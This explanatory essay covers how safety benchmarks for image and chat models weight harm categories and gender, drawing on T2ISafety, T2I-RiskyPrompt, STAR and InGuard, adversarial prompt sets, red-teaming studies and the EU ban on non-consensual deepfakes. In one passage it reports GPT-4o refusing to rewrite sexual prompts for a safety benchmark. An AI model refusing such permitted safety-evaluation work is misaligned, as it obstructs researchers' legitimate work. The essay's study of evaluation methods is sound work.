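A team that knows why women appear so often in its prompts still has to decide how many prompts about women to include. It has to make the same decision for every kind of harm. It can use equal numbers, match the proportions found in observed misuse, give more weight to worse harms, or concentrate on the prompts that models handle worst.

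An invented image model shows how much the choice matters.

| Request | Unsafe rate | Share of observed misuse | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a real person in a photo | 10% | 15% | 20 |
| Erotic picture of an invented adult | 50% | 80% | 1 |
| Picture that calls for violence against a minority | 30% | 5% | 10 |

If the three kinds of request count equally, the model's unsafe rate is 30%. If they count by their share of misuse, it is 43%. Multiplying each share by its severity, and rescaling so that the weights add up to one, gives about 20%. All three numbers are correct descriptions of the same model. (Rankings can change in the same way, as they did for SafeGen and UCE.)

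A balanced benchmark suits a developer who is looking for weaknesses. With 300 prompts for each kind of harm, a failure on a rare harm is as easy to detect as one on a common harm. Equal numbers of similar prompts about women and men also make it easier to compare results for the two groups. The overall score means little by itself, though, because hardly any service receives equal numbers of each kind of harmful request.

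A company that wants to know how often its product will fail needs the observed shares, which are one way to fill in the "goal distribution" that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for. But in the example, 40 of the 43 percentage points come from erotic pictures of people who don't exist. Weighting failures by severity reduces their contribution to just under half of the score, which then reflects damage more than the number of failures.

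Hard prompts test whether a safeguard holds up against someone trying to defeat it. They also help tell good models apart, since these may all refuse the easy requests. However, selecting hard prompts changes which prompts remain in each category, so the unsafe rate no longer indicates how often ordinary harmful requests succeed.

The effect can be large. *InGuard* reports that, in tests of pornographic prompts, the image model Z-Image-Turbo produced risky images for 16% of prompts from I2P, 46% from Six-CD and 50% from Ring-A-Bell. Six-CD includes a prompt only if at least four of five images generated from it were unsafe, and Ring-A-Bell optimised its prompts against older versions of Stable Diffusion.

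A set of hard cases can also lack variety. The Vendi score estimates how many clearly different kinds of picture a set contains. It was between 12 and 16 for Ring-A-Bell, depending on the image model, and between 41 and 56 for I2P. Size may explain some of this gap, since the percentages are consistent with about 58 pornographic prompts from Ring-A-Bell and 188 from I2P.

### What recent benchmarks chose

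Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) balanced the toxicity tasks in their benchmark, *T2ISafety*, which covers fairness, toxicity and privacy, divided into 12 tasks and 44 categories. They gathered about 70,000 prompts from public collections such as DiffusionDB and selected 2,669 for testing, including 296 to 300 for each of the six toxicity tasks. Sexual content is one of these tasks, so it makes up 11% of the test, compared with 49% of the pool that Bavalatti and colleagues studied.

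The prompt statistics in *T2ISafety* give the number of prompts for each task but not how many mention women or men. The 297 sexual prompts could be almost entirely about women. Ordinary prompts in DiffusionDB describe women about twice as often as men, which is some reason to expect an imbalance.

Gender does come into the fairness test. It uses 236 prompts about "a person" with some trait, activity or illness, and compares the people in the pictures with an even split. If P is the share of each group and n the number of groups, the score is

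1 − H(P) / log n, where H(P) = −Σ P log P

An even split scores 0, and a set of pictures that shows only one group scores 1. The model HunyuanDiT scored 0.339 for gender. If the team calculated that score over all the pictures, about 83% of the people were of one gender. The score doesn't show which gender, so anyone studying the overrepresentation of women also needs the percentages.

The scores for individual harms should also be read with some caution, because the main paper gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 a safety rate of 54.3% on hate, while the supplement gives 96.9%.

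Zhang and colleagues derived T2I-RiskyPrompt's six main categories and 14 subcategories from the usage policies of four image services and three technology companies. The main categories are roughly equal in size, but the subcategories range from fewer than 300 prompts to more than 800. The team chose some of these sizes. For copyright, it had a language model write five prompts for each of 203 pictures of Disney and Pokémon characters and another 1,000 prompts for company logos. The number of copyright prompts therefore doesn't show how often people ask for such pictures.

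People checked the category labels and recorded what made the resulting images risky. The most common reason for the "explicit" label, at 38%, was exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts, so a topless man would not count. Zhang and colleagues also list 20 keywords for each subcategory. None of the lists includes "woman", although a phrase about emphasising "her body" appears under borderline pornography and "masked man" appears under theft. The lists can't be used to count prompts that mention women, because GPT-4o picked the words that best represented the risk.

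GPT-4o polished the other prompts but refused to polish the sexual ones, so the team trained a Llama 3 model to do it, using original and polished prompts from the other categories. Any difference in style between the sexual prompts and the rest could come from this change of model.

Similar numbers of prompts in each category don't guarantee varied wording either. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, a single keyword can detect about 90% of the prompts on bloody content, and the same is true of drug crimes.

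*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) balanced the groups that red-teamers targeted. In the study, 225 people attacked a proprietary chat model, producing 8,360 conversations. A program wrote each person's instructions by randomly combining a rule to break, a level of aggression and a use for the chatbot. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a gender, an ethnic group or a combination of the two. The red-teamers chose the specific topic themselves.

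The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the groups. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team couldn't recruit enough participants from those groups to rate the conversations.

To check coverage more broadly, the team sorted samples from four sources into 20 topics. One topic, which the team labelled as gender and race bias and women, made up 25% of STAR's conversations, compared with 4% of Anthropic's red-teaming data, 1% of data from an event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and 2% of real conversations that users had flagged. STAR's share is high because of its instructions. It shows that structured instructions can direct people to a subject they would otherwise rarely test, not that such bias is common.

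The even coverage also showed that the model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. This difference would not have appeared in totals for women and men, because when gender and ethnicity were considered separately, the model was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one group than another.

STAR's results on who should judge the answers are less clear. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken a rule in 45% of cases. For other raters, the paper's text gives 30% and its table gives 39%. The same table gives 41% each for hate speech and stereotypes, so the combined figure should be 41%. The gap would then be about 4 points instead of 15, closer to the modest differences between women and men in DIVE.

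### Can equal numbers hide abuse of women?

Suppose a model fails on 30% of prompts about women and 10% of prompts about men. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its unsafe rate is 20%. If women are four-fifths of the targets, as they were in the sexualised Grok requests, the rate is 26%.

Equal numbers of men and women can also make a less useful improvement look as good as a better one. Reducing the rate for men from 10% to 0 lowers the balanced score by 5 points, and so does reducing the rate for women from 30% to 20%. With four women for every man, the first change would lower the score by 2 points and the second by 8. If real abuse has that ratio, a developer guided by the balanced score would undervalue the change for women, which protects more people.

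This objection is a good reason not to use the balanced total as an estimate of abuse, but a weak reason not to collect balanced prompts. With 500 prompts about each gender and unsafe rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between women and men is about 6.2 points. With 800 prompts about women and 200 about men, it is 7.7 points. The balanced set therefore makes it easier to detect that a model treats women worse, as long as the testers publish both rates.

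### What observed misuse leaves out

A benchmark that copies observed misuse depends on who could see the misuse and had a reason to report it. For example, about 30% of the flagged conversations that Weidinger and colleagues used were requests for advice or recommendations, and many others concerned computer code or the chatbot's refusals. Users had flagged them because the chatbot did something they didn't want. A user who asks for a degrading story about a colleague and gets it has little reason to flag the conversation.

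None of the three red-teaming datasets fully overlapped with these conversations. Weidinger and colleagues reasonably conclude that red-teamers need to cover more real failures. But subjects missing from the complaints may still be harmful.

Existing safeguards distort the record too. If a service already blocks most attempts to undress women, its log of harmful images will contain few such images. A benchmark built from that log would give these requests little weight, and a new version of the service could lose the safeguard with hardly any effect on its score. Testers should use all requests where they can, including the blocked ones.

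Using observed shares is a particular problem for groups with few recorded incidents. As Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out, harms to LGBTQ+ people, young people or migrants may go unexamined if the prompts don't reflect their experiences. If a benchmark includes three prompts about a group because its source contained only three incidents, the next team will still know almost nothing about that group. A minimum number of prompts per group would prevent this, and testers could still give the group a small weight in the total.

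The shares can also change quickly. After the fall in Grok's images of people in minimal attire, a benchmark matched to the first week of 2026 would have been out of date by the middle of the month.

### Who decides what is severe?

*InGuard* reports that most image-safety benchmarks record which risks a prompt carries and how often it leads to a risky image, but not how severe the risk is. The paper's benchmark, RevGen, has 10,000 prompts and grades the pornographic and gory ones by severity. A program wrote the prompts from real pictures, so who appears in those pictures matters as much as it does for SafeGenExplicit56k.

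Grading can work well for what a picture shows, but the severity of a sexual image also depends on whether the person in it is real and consented. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, described such images as gender-based violence that mainly targets women and girls.

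The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate body parts or explicit sexual acts without their consent, according to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, even if nobody used a real photo to make it. The ban does not affect legal nudity, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

A benchmark based on this judgement would rate a fake nude of a classmate much worse than an equally explicit picture of an invented adult. An NSFW detector might give both pictures the same score.

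However, the law doesn't supply numerical weights. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover for any prohibited AI practice, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to label AI-generated content. Because the higher limit isn't specific to intimate deepfakes, the ratio between the fines doesn't measure how much worse a deepfake is than a missing label. The ban's exact scope is also unclear. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear, which may not count as showing intimate body parts. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

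### Using one set of prompts for several purposes

Testers don't need a separate dataset for each purpose. They can run a model once and combine the unsafe rate in each category, u_c, with weights of their choice, v_c, that add up to 1, instead of using the dataset's own shares. The reweighted score is

T = Σ v_c × u_c

The categories can be harms, groups of people or combinations such as "sexual prompts about men". A benchmark that treats k categories equally sets each v_c to 1/k. One that matches the world sets v_c to the category's share of observed misuse. One that also accounts for severity multiplies that share by a severity score and rescales the result.

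Reweighting makes the score less precise if a small category gets a large weight. With n_c independent prompts in category c, the standard error is

√(Σ v_c² × u_c(1 − u_c) / n_c)

If the unsafe rates are similar, the effective number of prompts, 1 / Σ(v_c² / n_c), expresses the loss more simply. The table below applies this formula to two datasets of 1,000 prompts each.

| Prompts about women and men | Effective number with equal weights | Effective number with weights of 80% and 20% |
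|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1,000 | 735 |
| 800 and 200 | 640 | 1,000 |

Each dataset is best for the purpose its proportions suit, but the balanced one loses less when testers use it for the other purpose. This favours collecting roughly equal numbers and weighting the results by real-world shares afterwards, unless the team is sure it will only ever need one overall total.

The loss can be much larger. T2ISafety has 2,433 prompts on toxicity and privacy, but only 50 concern identity documents. A company that makes image software for banks might want forged documents to count for half the score, with the other eight tasks sharing the rest equally. The effective number of prompts would then fall to about 196, and the standard error for a rate near 50% would rise from 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

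Reweighting a benchmark cannot make up for missing prompts. *T2ISafety* acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't adequately cover deepfakes, and giving its sexual prompts more weight would not fill that gap. Reweighting by category also cannot restore the easy prompts that a team removed to make its benchmark harder.

Because the weights can change a ranking, testers should choose them before they see the results. Otherwise a developer could try several sets and publish the one that makes its model look best.

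### What a report should contain

Red-teaming teams rarely document their choices, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note. Readers need the following information to judge whether a skew affects the results:

- Origin of each prompt: the source dataset, the search term, concept or picture behind the prompt, and any program that rewrote or filtered it. With this record, others can remove one source and recalculate.
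- Comparison text: the ordinary prompts or other text that the team used to decide whether a word is overrepresented. The team should process both texts in the same way and count pronouns and names as well as "woman" and "man".
- Scores per category and group: the unsafe rate, number of prompts and margin of error for each, including combinations such as violent prompts about women. Any total should come with its weights.
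- Matched harmless prompts: requests that share important words with the risky ones, such as a medical diagram of a breast, with a separate refusal rate for women and men.
- Detector error per group: the false positive rate and sensitivity for images of women and of men, measured on pictures from the models in the test. If people judged the pictures, the report should describe who they were.
- Number of distinct prompts: how many remain after merging near-duplicates, and the similarity threshold for merging.

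Scoring every combination separately takes many prompts. Nine kinds of harm and two genders, with 300 prompts for each combination, require 5,400 prompts. Adding five ethnic groups raises the number to 27,000, not counting matched harmless prompts. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a team that doesn't expect the groups' characteristics to interact can spread the same number of prompts over more groups. It can then report reliable results for each gender and each ethnic group, but not for every combination. This approach can miss harms that affect a particular combination. In STAR, the model's tendency to stereotype women of colour appeared only when the STAR team looked at gender and ethnicity together.
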